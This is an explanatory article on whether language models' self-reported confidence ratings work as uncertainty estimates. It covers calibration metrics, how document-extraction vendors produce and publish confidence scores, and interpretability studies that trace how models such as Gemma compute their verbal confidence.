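# Can a chatbot's stated confidence replace an uncertainty estimate in an AI product?

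## What a stated confidence is and what it would have to do

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue a given text. Many products built on such a model show a confidence score next to its output. Often the score comes from asking the model to rate its own answer.

Suppose a firm's software sends a scanned supplier invoice to a model and asks for the total, along with a confidence rating of low, medium or high. The model returns 4,310.00 and "high", and a clerk sees the amount with a green label beside it. This arrangement is ordinary. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025), for example, describes a tool called LlamaExtractor that can return a confidence score and a brief rationale for every field it reads.

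The green label is a stated confidence, which is a language model's rating of its own answer, written out on request as a word, a category or a number. Research papers call this verbal or verbalized confidence. An uncertainty estimate is a number or category that somebody has checked against known outcomes to establish how it relates to the chance of error. Clients who ask for a confidence score usually want an uncertainty estimate but often get a stated confidence.

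### How the model produces the answer and the rating

A language model works in tokens, pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step the network takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write the probability of a whole output *y* for an input *x* as a product over these steps:

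$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each factor is a token probability, the probability the network assigned to one piece of text given the input and everything already written. Programming interfaces that expose these probabilities return their logarithms, which engineers call "logprobs".

For the invoice, this loop generates the digits of the total one piece at a time and then continues in the same way. The network's input now contains the instruction, the invoice, the total and the name of the next field, "confidence". The network might give 0.86 to "high", 0.12 to "medium" and 0.02 to "low", and the software adds "high" to the text. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) writes this as π(*c* | *x*, *r*, *a*), where the model generates the confidence *c* from the question *x*, the reasoning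 *r* and the answer *a*. No separate step measures confidence between the answer and the rating. If the output format puts the rating before the answer, the rating cannot draw on the answer, because a rating can use only the text that comes before it, as *CALIBER* (2026) explains.

The 0.86 in this example is the probability that the word "high" comes next, not the probability that the total is right. The token probabilities of the digits don't give the clerk that probability either. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that such figures represent uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim. The probability is split among "4,310.00", "4310.00" and "EUR 4,310", even though all three are the same total.

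The mechanism alone doesn't support critics' inference that the rating is only text and measures nothing. The same loop produced the total, and totals are often right.

### What the word "confidence" promises

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that in machine learning generally, a confidence score is a number that engineers extract from a predictive model, for example from the probabilities it gives to each class. The word still sounds technical when a model writes out its own rating, and a buyer who reads "confidence: high" will take it as information about the chance that this output is wrong. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) also calls for confidence that indicates how likely an answer is to be correct, so that a system can hand doubtful cases to an expert.

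In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Singapore bank OCBC say that approving extracted fields without a human check would require a calibrated probability for each field and, on top of it, a guaranteed limit on the error rate among the fields the system accepts.

The words "for each field" are important. Suppose a vendor knows that its model gets 95% of totals right and prints "95%" on every invoice. The figure is true, but it doesn't help the clerk decide which invoice to open. A useful label has to have a definite meaning and also differ between good and bad outputs.

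### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers at that level that are correct. If *p* is the stated confidence as a score between 0 and 1, and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then scores are perfectly calibrated when Pr(*y* = 1 | *p*) = *p*. For example, 80% of the answers marked 80% would be correct. Discrimination is the extent to which correct answers receive higher scores than wrong ones.

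A score can have either property without the other. Suppose a model extracts 100 totals and gets 70 right. If it gives every total a confidence of 70%, its scores are perfectly calibrated but can't be used to find the 30 errors. If it gives every correct total 95% and every wrong one 90%, the scores rank the totals perfectly but are badly calibrated, since none of the totals marked 90% is right.

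Researchers mostly report three measures. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts *N* answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each group *b* by its size *n_b*:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Read it as the typical distance between the percentage on the label and the percentage that turned out right.

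The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Read it as an average penalty per answer, heaviest for a confident mistake. A score of 50% on everything earns 0.25.

The AUROC (the name stands for the area under a curve from signal detection) compares the score *s*⁺ of a random correct answer with the score *s*⁻ of a random wrong one:

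$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Applied to the 100 totals, the measures disagree sharply.

| Score given to 100 totals, 70 of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
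|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every total | 0 | 0.210 | 0.5 |
| 95% on right totals, 90% on wrong ones | 0.305 | 0.245 | 1 |
| 95% on every total | 0.250 | 0.273 | 0.5 |
| 100% on right totals, 0% on wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The constant 70% does better on both ECE and the Brier score than the 95/90 score, even though the 95/90 score could catch every error. With a review threshold of 92% applied to that score (the level below which an output goes to a person), the clerk would get all 30 wrong totals and none of the right ones. Someone with a set of checked examples can also recalibrate the 95/90 score by mapping 95% to "right" and 90% to "wrong". No mapping can do this for the constant, which gives right and wrong totals the same number. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) argues against relying on ECE with a similar example. For a model that is right half the time, a constant 50% gets the same perfect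 ECE as an oracle, while a score of 75% on correct answers and 25% on wrong ones has the worst ECE of the four candidates compared.

Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the scores are grouped. The table's value of 0.305 comes from putting 90% and 95% in separate groups. Putting them in one group lowers it to 0.235, although the scores are the same.

A confidence scale made of words, such as "high" and "medium", has no numerical values, so ECE and Brier scores can't be computed until someone assigns them. AUROC needs only the order of the words, but the way it handles ties matters a great deal. Suppose 63 of the 70 correct totals are marked "high" and seven "medium", while 21 of the 30 wrong totals are marked "high" and nine "medium". About two thirds of the pairings of a correct total with a wrong one are then ties, and the AUROC is 0.60. The formula that Sanz-Guerrero and von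 der Wense print gives no credit for ties, which is harmless for finely graded scores but here would give 0.27, apparently far worse than chance. For the clerk, a total marked "high" in this example is right 75% of the time, compared with 70% for all totals.

In real data, too, a confidence signal can be better calibrated than another but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares stated confidence with sampling agreement, the share of repeated runs on the same input that give the same answer, on 842 trivia and mathematics questions. Stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE), 0.037 against 0.070. The paper then splits the Brier score into calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy.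 Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups of answers with different confidence levels. Sampling agreement had about twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The calibrated stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the average accuracy, much like a weather forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day. The models were small, from the Qwen2.5 family with at most 7 billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to larger ones, but a low ECE can hide poor resolution at any model size.

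*Beyond Logprobs* (2026), by Kumar, who works at a software vendor, measured stated confidence on invoices as a baseline for a new scoring method. OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, extracted 267 fields from real invoices and rated each from 0 to 100. About 73% of the fields were right. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.692, an ECE of 0.163 and a Brier score of 0.213. They contained some information about which fields were wrong, but a constant rating of 73% would have had a better Brier score, about 0.195. Jin and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.70 for two newer models on invoices from the same public collection.

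Papers use these terms differently, so anyone comparing such figures should check each paper's definitions. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" for what other papers call discrimination. The "AUC" in Tian and colleagues is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, so an AUC of 0.88 there is not the same as an AUROC of 0.88. The "MSE" in Lin and colleagues is the Brier score.

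### Where the practice comes from

Two early papers on stated confidence appeared in 2022. In one, Lin and colleagues had GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, answer questions from 21 kinds of arithmetic task and measured how often it was right on each sub-task. They then trained it further, on about 10,000 examples, to write that accuracy after its answer, either as a number such as "61%" or as one of five words, each standing for a fifth of the scale. When they tested it on unfamiliar problems, the written numbers clearly beat a constant guess on questions with several correct answers (a Brier score of 0.220 against 0.341), but only matched it on multiplication and division.

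In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave a model a question and an answer it had proposed, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability the model assigned to "True". They called this P(True). It is a token probability, so the model doesn't write a rating. In models of up to 52 billion parameters, P(True) was useful for distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, and it was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples.

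A year later, Tian and colleagues asked chatbots to state their confidence as a percentage, without the extra training. For the chatbots of 2023, these percentages were often better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated answers. All of these results concern models that have long had successors, and later measurements have superseded them. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found Brier scores from 0.103 to 0.367 across 15 more recent models on one set of 200 questions.

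A product that prompts a chatbot for low, medium or high confidence uses the format of Lin and colleagues' 2022 work but leaves out the step in which they tied each word to a measured accuracy.

### Three questions about one label

People arguing about confidence scores tend to switch between three questions: whether the rating comes from some internal state of the network, whether it predicts errors, and whether anyone has checked it on this product's data. A yes to one of these doesn't answer the others.

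A rating could accurately reflect a model's internal state and still miss the errors. Kumar observes that mistakes in document work often start with an unreadable scan or noise from the text recognition, and a model that copies the noise cleanly gives high token probabilities to a wrong value. Any internal signal of ease would be misleading in such a case. Conversely, Lin and colleagues grant that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, without having a corresponding internal state. That difference matters a lot to a researcher who wants honest models, but the clerk can use an imitation as long as it keeps working on the invoices that come in.

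A model's calibration on one set of questions is a weak guide to its calibration on another. Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for its confidence in the same way on three sets of questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.068 on trivia, 0.234 on science exam questions and 0.389 on questions that play on common misconceptions. A supplier who had tested only the trivia would have reported a low error that didn't hold for the other two sets.

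A supplier also can't look the answer up. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them, although OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included some. They offer this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Even complete results would describe benchmark questions, so the firm with the invoices would still have to check the label against its own totals.

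## What clients ask for and what products supply

In a 2025 discussion of confidence scores on a public forum, a user called JustTesting described projects in which colleagues customised language models for individual clients. Some of those clients asked for confidence scores. The colleagues replied that they could supply them but that the numbers wouldn't reflect actual certainty, and the clients answered, "that's fine, we want it anyways". JustTesting, who didn't work on the projects, doesn't name the firm or the clients, or say what the clients did with the scores. The account is a second-hand illustration and doesn't show how many clients think this way.

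### Evidence that clients want scores

Better evidence comes from people who ask vendors for help in public. One of them, mmilanov76, commented on *Evaluating the quality of AI document data extraction* (2025) by james_croft, who works at Microsoft. The commenter wrote that older machine-learning models gave the team a confidence factor for each extracted value in real time, which the team used to decide whether a person had to check the value. The commenter asked what should trigger that check when a language model does the extraction, and james_croft suggested computing a score from the token probabilities.

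Users make similar requests on the forum of UiPath, which sells software for automating office work. Runanaz_Syed complained that when the older extractor missed a field and the generative one found it, the confidence score was always 0. Another user with the same problem had stopped using the score and instead checked whether the value had the expected length or opening characters. In *How to get confidence score for a table using Modern Document Understanding*, s.dineshbabu wanted scores for the cells of a table. A thread on checking confidence scores, linked from *Unbale to fetch confidence score for extracted data*, had 3,876 views. Box, which sells cloud storage and document tools, says that one of the questions developers ask it most often is "How do I know when the AI got it wrong?"

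This evidence is thin because the UiPath users already had a product with scores in it, a view count doesn't separate buyers from casual readers, and Box reported the question while announcing a new feature. These sources show that the demand exists, but not what share of clients have it. The most precise statement from the buyer's side is still the requirement for automatic approval that Jin and colleagues set out at OCBC.

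The comment by mmilanov76 also suggests where the demand comes from. Text-recognition and classification software returned scores long before anyone used language models for this work, and firms built workflows around those scores. Microsoft advises customers of its older form-reading software to improve the quality of their documents if the score for the recognised text is low, and to consider adding human review. In such a workflow, a rule compares the score with a threshold and sends the document either to a person or straight through. A firm that replaces the old extractor with a language model still has this rule, so it still needs a score. JustTesting's clients may have been in this position, though the story doesn't confirm it.

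The older scores weren't straightforward probabilities of being right either. UiPath's *Document Understanding* says that some of its models almost always return values between 0.9 and 1, while others spread their scores much more evenly. With a review threshold of 0.85, people would check almost nothing from the first kind of model and a good deal from the second. UiPath therefore expects thresholds to differ between models. Clients who miss their old scores may really want the threshold that somebody had tuned to their documents, and a new score in the same format doesn't supply one.

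### Routing, informing and keeping records

Box says the main use of its scores is human review, with low-scoring fields going to a person and the rest going through automatically. Layerup's *Confidence Engine* describes a similar arrangement for insurance, where cases are resolved automatically or sent to an underwriter depending on their scores. For routing, what matters most is discrimination, meaning how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The scores can be on any scale as long as someone has found a threshold that works.

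Some products discard output that scores below the threshold instead of sending it to a person for review. Anthropic's *Code Review* scores each possible bug from 0 to 100 and by default posts only those that reach 80. The programmer is therefore never told about a real bug that gets a low score, whereas a correct invoice total with a low score only takes a clerk a minute to check.

A score can also go straight to the end user. *How Confident Is Your AI*, by schiiss, describes projects that extracted data from thousands of contracts into a report, where users could trust the green values and concentrate on checking the yellow and red ones. These users have no threshold of their own and no record of past errors to compare with the colours. The colours' usefulness therefore depends on what share of the green values is right. If a quarter of them are wrong, users who trust the green values will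 miss those errors.

The remaining use of confidence scores is as a record for auditors. UiPath's *Next-gen intelligent document processing* says that specialised models supply the "confidence scores required for audit", but doesn't say who requires them. Adlib's *Confidence scoring for AI extraction* advertises that customers can export field scores for audit. Box, by contrast, neither saves nor logs its scores, so a customer who wants a record has to capture them when the response arrives.

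A stored score can show that a firm followed its own rule, for example that it accepted an invoice because the score was 0.93 and the threshold was 0.90. To judge whether the rule was sensible, an auditor would also need to know how often outputs above 0.90 had turned out to be wrong with the same model on similar documents. A number that measures nothing would still pass the procedural check, so a client who needs only a completed field in a log could rationally "want it anyways", but using that number to route invoices would be a costly mistake.

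### Box and Microsoft: scores computed from several signals

Box says it gets several responses to the same extraction request and measures how consistent they are. Its score is therefore a form of sampling agreement, not the model's rating of itself. Box lists ways to vary the responses, such as adding randomness, rewording the instructions or changing the order of the fields. It combines the responses into one result based on how often each value came back, and estimates the score from that frequency.

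Each score also comes with a label and a recommended action.

| Box score | Label | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | High | Accept the response |
| 0.70 to 0.89 | Medium | Verify the response |
| Below 0.70 | Low | Review the response |

Box describes these thresholds as suggestions that may change as more test data comes in. It says a score of 0.70 may be enough for tagging documents in a library, but not for financial data from an invoice.

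Every score in Box's published examples is a multiple of one eighth: 0.375, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. That would fit a system that collects eight responses, although Box doesn't give the number. If so, "High" means all eight agreed, since seven out of eight is 0.875, and "Medium" means six or seven did. A customer who moved the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 would then change nothing.

Box shows one example with an unclear picture of a driving licence. The model read the name as "SAMPTEO NER" with a score of 0.5, so the customer would have known to check it. The state scored 0.875 and was correct. One example does not establish how well the scores work in general, and agreement between responses can also fall for reasons unrelated to legibility. In Box's example of an invoice field called "company_name", the model may return the seller in some responses and the customer in others, which lowers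 the score even though both names are readable. The low score is still useful because the firm can fix the problem by writing a better field description.

Microsoft's Content Understanding, a cloud service that extracts data from documents, images and recordings, instead combines several inputs into a score for each field, according to Microsoft's *Azure Content Understanding GPT-5 Series Guide* (August 2026). The company doesn't list those inputs. It reports that a new scoring method improved AUROC over the previous one by about 9% with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and about 14% with GPT-5.2.

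Microsoft doesn't publish the AUROC values, so a buyer can't tell how good the new score is. A 14% rise could mean AUROC went from 0.60 to 0.68 or from 0.80 to 0.91. Because AUROC can't exceed 1, the old score's AUROC with GPT-5.2 was at most about 0.88, and customers were setting thresholds on that score. The 14% figure measures improvement in discrimination, not calibration.

In its guide, Microsoft reports a significant drop in the quality of confidence scores with two small models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, and advises against using them where confidence matters. It also suggests GPT-5 Mini as a cheaper choice for some video and image work, so a customer who picks a model by price and accuracy alone could lose a usable score without noticing. Microsoft tells customers to set thresholds separately for each field and to recalibrate them whenever they switch models.

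### Extend and UiPath: scores that vanished with a better model

Extend, which sells document processing, is phasing out a score based on token probabilities. According to *Extraction Performance* (2025), the company's running list of versions, the field for this score comes back empty from version 4.6.0 (8 December 2025) onward. Extend describes that version as a major improvement on all its extraction tasks.

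The consequences depend on how the customer wrote the old rule. Extend's *Confidence Scores* warns that a condition built on the old score "will silently never fire on current processors". Suppose a firm's rule sends an invoice to a clerk if the score is below 0.95. After the upgrade there is no score to compare, so the rule never applies and doubtful invoices go through without review. If the rule had instead approved invoices that scored above 0.95, every invoice would wait for a person, which is expensive, but staff would notice quickly.

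UiPath has the same problem with newer models but still reports a confidence score. UiPath's *Runtime* says that its tool for extracting data from complex documents estimates confidence from token probabilities, and that if a model doesn't return them, every value it predicts gets a confidence of 1.0. A field that the model doesn't extract gets 0. UiPath's *Model configuration* lists the models that don't return token probabilities: four from Google's Gemini 3.1 and 3.5 series, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Older models that the tool offers, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, aren't on that list.

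For the clerk with the invoices, a constant 1.0 is worse than an empty field. It looks like the best possible score and passes any threshold, but like any constant it has an AUROC of 0.5. Its expected calibration error (ECE) equals the model's error rate. UiPath advertises generative extraction "with confidence scoring", and its *The evolution of IDP* says that the company's models give confidence scores for every prediction. That can be literally true of a model that returns 1.0 every time, so a buyer has to read the configuration notes to find out whether the scores vary.

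An older UiPath component, the Generative Extractor, does the opposite. In its usage advice, UiPath says that generative models "do not provide confidence levels" for their predictions and that such levels aren't the best way to detect errors anyway. It recommends asking the same question in two, three or even five different ways and sending the field to a person if the answers differ. This fits Runanaz_Syed's complaint about scores of 0. One UiPath product therefore reports a missing confidence level as zero while another reports it as complete confidence, so the same threshold sends every value from the first to a person and none from the second.

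Around 2024, UiPath's guide *Understanding validation on extractions and extraction performance* said that the preview language model in its software for reading business messages had no confidence levels. The model returned only 1 for a prediction and 0 for none, so moving the threshold did not change the results. The current version of the guide describes a single "occurrence confidence" for each extraction by the generative model. This is the likelihood that a detected item matches its label, for example that a message really contains a request for a statement of account. A different, specialised model also returns a separate confidence in the extracted content. The generative model gives one number in place of both, and a user could easily mistake it for the chance that an extracted detail, such as an account number, is right.

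### Products that ask the model

The practice that critics object to is easy to find, and some vendors describe it openly. Algoscale's glossary entry *Confidence Score* says that when a language model extracts data, the model generates the score as part of its output because it is prompted to. The entry calls the score a measure of the model's certainty and suggests that an invoice number with a score of 0.95 can go directly into a firm's accounting system, with no step to test the score first.

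AWS, Amazon's cloud division, publishes the full prompt that its sample document-processing software uses to get confidence scores from a language model. The software can send this prompt in a separate request after extraction. According to AWS's *Assessment Feature*, the request includes the extracted values and information from the source document, such as confidence data from the text recognition. The prompt asks for a score between 0 and 1 for each field, with a reason and the field's position on the page. One example gives a bank routing number 0.75 because it is "visible but slightly blurred".

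AWS defines its scale by the strength of the evidence. A score of 0.8 to 0.9 means strong evidence with minor uncertainty, 0.6 to 0.7 means reasonable evidence but some ambiguity, and the lowest scores mean "little to no supporting evidence". The definition doesn't include how often a value with a given score is correct. The interface shows a score of 0.92 as "92.0%", which makes a rating of the evidence look like a probability. The percentage appears in green if the score reaches the threshold and in red if it doesn't.

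In the AWS design, the customer chooses the assessing model separately, so it needn't be the model that extracted the data. If the two differ, the score is one model's assessment of another's output rather than a stated confidence in the strict sense, and a change to either model could affect it. AWS also suggests putting the thresholds into the prompt, for example that financial data requires 0.90 or more, so the model generates its score from text that includes the threshold. Customers can't assume that a score means the same thing with the threshold in the prompt as without it, although AWS presents including it as a way to get consistent evaluations.

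According to its *Qualifying LLM accuracy*, Sensible, another document-extraction company, asks the model to report its uncertainties in fixed phrases, such as "multiple possible answers" or "ambiguous query", instead of numbers. One phrase marks an inferred answer. For example, if a document lists subtotals of $15 and $30 but no total, the model can return 45 and report that it inferred the figure. Sensible warns that models can report these signals inaccurately and refers readers to Lin and colleagues. In its announcement of the feature, Sensible says the signals also help customers improve their prompts.

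"Multiple possible answers" is often more useful to a clerk than 0.62, because the clerk then knows to look for another total on the page and can check whether there is one. But "confident answer" implies as much reliability as a green label, and somebody still has to count how often each phrase appears with a wrong value.

Extend replaced its token-probability score with a language-model system that reviews each extraction, lists possible problems and gives a score from 1 to 5. Byatnal (2026), in *Introducing Review Agent*, argues that the usual scores measure the wrong thing. Text-recognition confidence shows whether the software read the characters correctly, and token probabilities show how likely the wording was, but neither shows whether the value answers the question. For example, a model can copy the subtotal correctly when the firm wanted the total. Byatnal says that a meaningful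 score requires the model to reason about its own extraction.

The diagnosis is sound, and Kumar's observation about cleanly copied errors supports it, but the review may not catch those errors. A model that misinterpreted which amount the firm wanted may make the same mistake when it checks. The score also depends on factors other than the model's opinion. According to Extend's *Review Agent*, low text-recognition confidence can lower it, and breaking a rule the customer has marked as critical sets it to 1. Extend calls the result superior to the older scores but gives no figures for how often it finds an error. Its sample code also treats a missing review score as 5, the top mark, so a customer who copies that code will accept any field for which the review returned no score.

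### Which vendors publish results

Parallel, which sells automated web research, labels its answers "high", "medium" or "low". Unlike most of the others, it publishes the number of right and wrong answers for each label. Its *A new standard for verifiable AI web research* (2025) reports tests on three sets of questions from May 2025. Parallel doesn't explain how its system produces the labels. The AUROC values in the last column are calculated from Parallel's counts.

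| Question set | Correct among "high" | Correct among "medium" | Correct among "low" | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 211 of 217 (97%) | 23 of 32 (72%) | 20 of 31 (65%) | 0.81 |
| Medium | 116 of 119 (97%) | 19 of 23 (83%) | 6 of 16 (38%) | 0.86 |
| Hard | 55 of 64 (86%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 13 of 36 (36%) | 0.75 |

These labels help identify wrong answers. On the hard questions, a person who checked only the answers marked "low" would check 36 of 120 answers and find 23 of the 36 errors. On the easy questions, the same person would check 31 of 280 answers and find 11 of the 26 errors. These results roughly agree with Parallel's claim that checking the "low" answers typically halves the error rate.

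The labels' meaning depends on how hard the questions are, though. Answers marked "high" were wrong about 3% of the time on the easy set and 14% of the time on the hard one, and answers marked "low" went from mostly right to mostly wrong. The data also have weaknesses. Parallel wrote the tests itself, some of the groups are very small, and its published counts for the middle set give an overall accuracy of 89%, not the 80% in its summary.

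Other vendors make stronger claims with less evidence. Box says that its scores are "calibrated to approximate real-world correctness probabilities", but its documentation gives no accuracy figures for any score or label. The scores in its examples also look like the raw share of responses that agree, rather than values adjusted to match observed accuracy. Microsoft reports improvements in ranking without the starting values. AWS, Sensible and Extend describe their methods in detail but don't include error rates for the scores.

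LlamaIndex, which makes LlamaExtract, publishes no figures either, but it is unusually frank about what its scores mean. Its *Metadata Extensions* says that calibration varies with the service tier and version, so a score of 0.8 doesn't always mean an 80% chance of being correct. It also says that long free-text fields can score lower than short factual ones, and advises against using one threshold for both. Customers should test a threshold on a sample of their own documents with known correct values, counting how many errors it catches, how many it misses and how much checking it creates. They should repeat the test when they change versions or document types.

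## Whether the rating reflects anything inside the model

Testing a threshold on checked documents, as LlamaIndex advises, can help only if the score carries some information. Critics of stated confidence say the score can't, because the model writes its rating the same way it writes everything else.

### The argument that a rating is only text

A recent version of this argument appears in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* by Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026). All three work with a company called Duo Dimensio, and their paper recommends a different kind of model for decisions about numbers, so they may have an interest in the outcome. In the form that critics usually give it, the argument runs like this:

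1. The model produces the rating by predicting the next token, as it does with any other text.
2. From its training text the model learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do.
3. So the rating carries no information about whether this answer is right.

Vandeventer and colleagues defend the two premises but do not conclude that a rating measures nothing. They make the much weaker claim that stated confidence is only imperfectly linked to correctness and that somebody has to impose calibration from outside.

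A chatbot does produce the word "high" by predicting the next token, but the computation behind that prediction may or may not include some evaluation of the answer. Similarly, a working digital thermometer and a broken one can both show a temperature by lighting up segments on a display. To tell them apart, someone has to check whether a sensor is driving the display.

People hedge more about obscure facts than about famous ones, so a model that learns to predict hedging well also learns something about which claims are doubtful. But the hedging reflects what the writers were unsure of, and a model can get a date wrong that any historian would give without hesitation. After a model has learned from human text, developers train it further, and that training can include the model's own record of right and wrong answers. Lin and colleagues, for example, trained GPT-3 to state its measured accuracy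 on each type of arithmetic question.

Even if both premises were entirely true, the conclusion would follow only if no internal state that tracks correctness affected the rating. Researchers can test this by changing such a state and seeing whether the rating changes.

A correlation between ratings and correct answers doesn't establish that the ratings reflect anything inside the model. Suppose a model rated every handwritten invoice "medium" and every printed one "high". If handwriting causes more errors, these ratings would predict errors better than chance, even though the model hadn't evaluated any of the totals. They would also label every misread total on a printed invoice "high".

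### Tracing a rating through Gemma

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) looked for such a state in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose weights are public, so researchers can inspect and alter what happens inside it.

Gemma first answered trivia questions and got 77.4% right. A new prompt then showed Gemma each question and the answer it had given, followed by a line break, rating instructions, and the word "Confidence" with a colon. Gemma had to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without writing out any reasoning.

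For every token, each of Gemma's 62 layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. Through a mechanism called attention, the computation for a token can use the activations of earlier tokens but not later ones. The request for a rating comes after the line break that follows the answer, so the activations at that line break can't depend on the request. If they contain a confidence signal, the network computed it without using the request.

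To find such a signal, the researchers averaged the activations at the line break over 25 answers with very high ratings and over 25 with very low ones, then subtracted one average from the other. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference reflected confidence rather than correctness. Adding this difference to the activations for other questions raised Gemma's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. This technique, called steering, worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon, where Gemma produces the rating. It had no effect at the token directly after the line break.

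Next they removed the answer's information from the network by replacing the answer's tokens with an average over other answers. High ratings fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original activations at a single position, a method called patching. Restoring the line break at layer 25 brought back about 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the token after it brought back none.

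The activations at the line break might have carried only the content of the answer, so the researchers also swapped them between questions. When a question with a high rating received the activations from one with a low rating, its rating fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps in the opposite direction raised the rating. The shifts went beyond the disruption caused by control swaps between questions with similar ratings.

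Finally, the researchers blocked attention between particular positions to trace the signal's path. Blocking the final colon from attending directly to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. With a very short prompt, blocking it from attending to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break from attending to the answer had a similar effect, several layers earlier. This order suggests that the signal passes from the answer to the line break and then to the rating.

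The line break is only one route, however. With the full prompt, hiding the line break from all later tokens changed 20% of the ratings, while hiding the answer itself changed 70%. Kumaran and colleagues consider the route through the line break the dominant one, but these figures suggest that other routes could also be important. The exact route matters little to the "only text" argument, which fails because changing an internal confidence signal in Gemma changed its ratings.

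The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small 24B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Overwriting the activations at the line break with an average disrupted Gemma's ratings but made no difference to Magistral's. Magistral's reasoning text also carried the signal and probably served as a backup. About 92% of Magistral's ratings were "Almost certain", so there was little variation to explain. On multiple-choice exam questions, the swap in Gemma produced a trend that wasn't statistically significant.

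### More than token probability, but no better at finding errors

The rating isn't just a restatement of the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with six summaries of those probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the first. Together, the summaries explained 10% of the variance in the ratings, and adding the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The exact share depends on how the researchers fit the prediction, and in another of their analyses the activations explained about 75%.

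These percentages describe differences between ratings, not differences between right and wrong answers. Gemma's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 for telling right answers from wrong ones, slightly below the 0.75 for the answer's average token probability, even though the ratings drew on more information. Extra information can make a rating a worse guide if it is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

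An AUROC of 0.71 is still well above chance, so this model's ratings carry some information on these questions. Qwen's ratings did worse, with an AUROC of 0.65.

### When the rating misses what the network contains

Miao and Ungar (2026) report less favourable results in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, they measured how often a model answered correctly in 50 attempts. They then trained a probe, a small model that predicts something from a network's activations, to estimate this accuracy before the model began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured accuracy.

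Miao and Ungar trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, so they compared the two using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the network contains a good estimate of its own accuracy but does not use it when it writes the rating.

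A cosine near zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Values along perpendicular directions can also be correlated. For example, the height and weight axes on a chart are at right angles, but taller people tend to be heavier.

Miao and Ungar ran further checks that partly address this problem. After they removed ten directions that predicted accuracy, the activations still predicted stated confidence with 96 to 99% of the original fit. The strongest correlation between the directions that predicted accuracy and those that predicted stated confidence was mostly between 0.23 and 0.36, with a maximum of 0.40. Stated confidence and accuracy were therefore weakly related in this model.

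The findings are compatible with those from Gemma because the two papers studied different kinds of rating. Miao and Ungar asked their models how confident they were of solving a problem and told them not to solve it, so the rating was a forecast. The signal that Kumaran and colleagues found forms after the model answers. If a product puts the confidence field before the extracted value, its rating is also a forecast.

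In another test, Miao and Ungar asked for a rating and a solution in the same prompt. This time they calculated the directions by subtracting averages, much as in the Gemma steering experiment. The directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned when the model was asked only for a rating (cosine up to 0.26), but pointed in opposing directions when it was asked for both (cosine as low as −0.63). Miao and Ungar's explanation is that the reasoning process disturbs the rating. This is doubtful, because the rating comes first in the prompt they print, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Still, the result suggests that the form of a request can change how the rating relates to accuracy.

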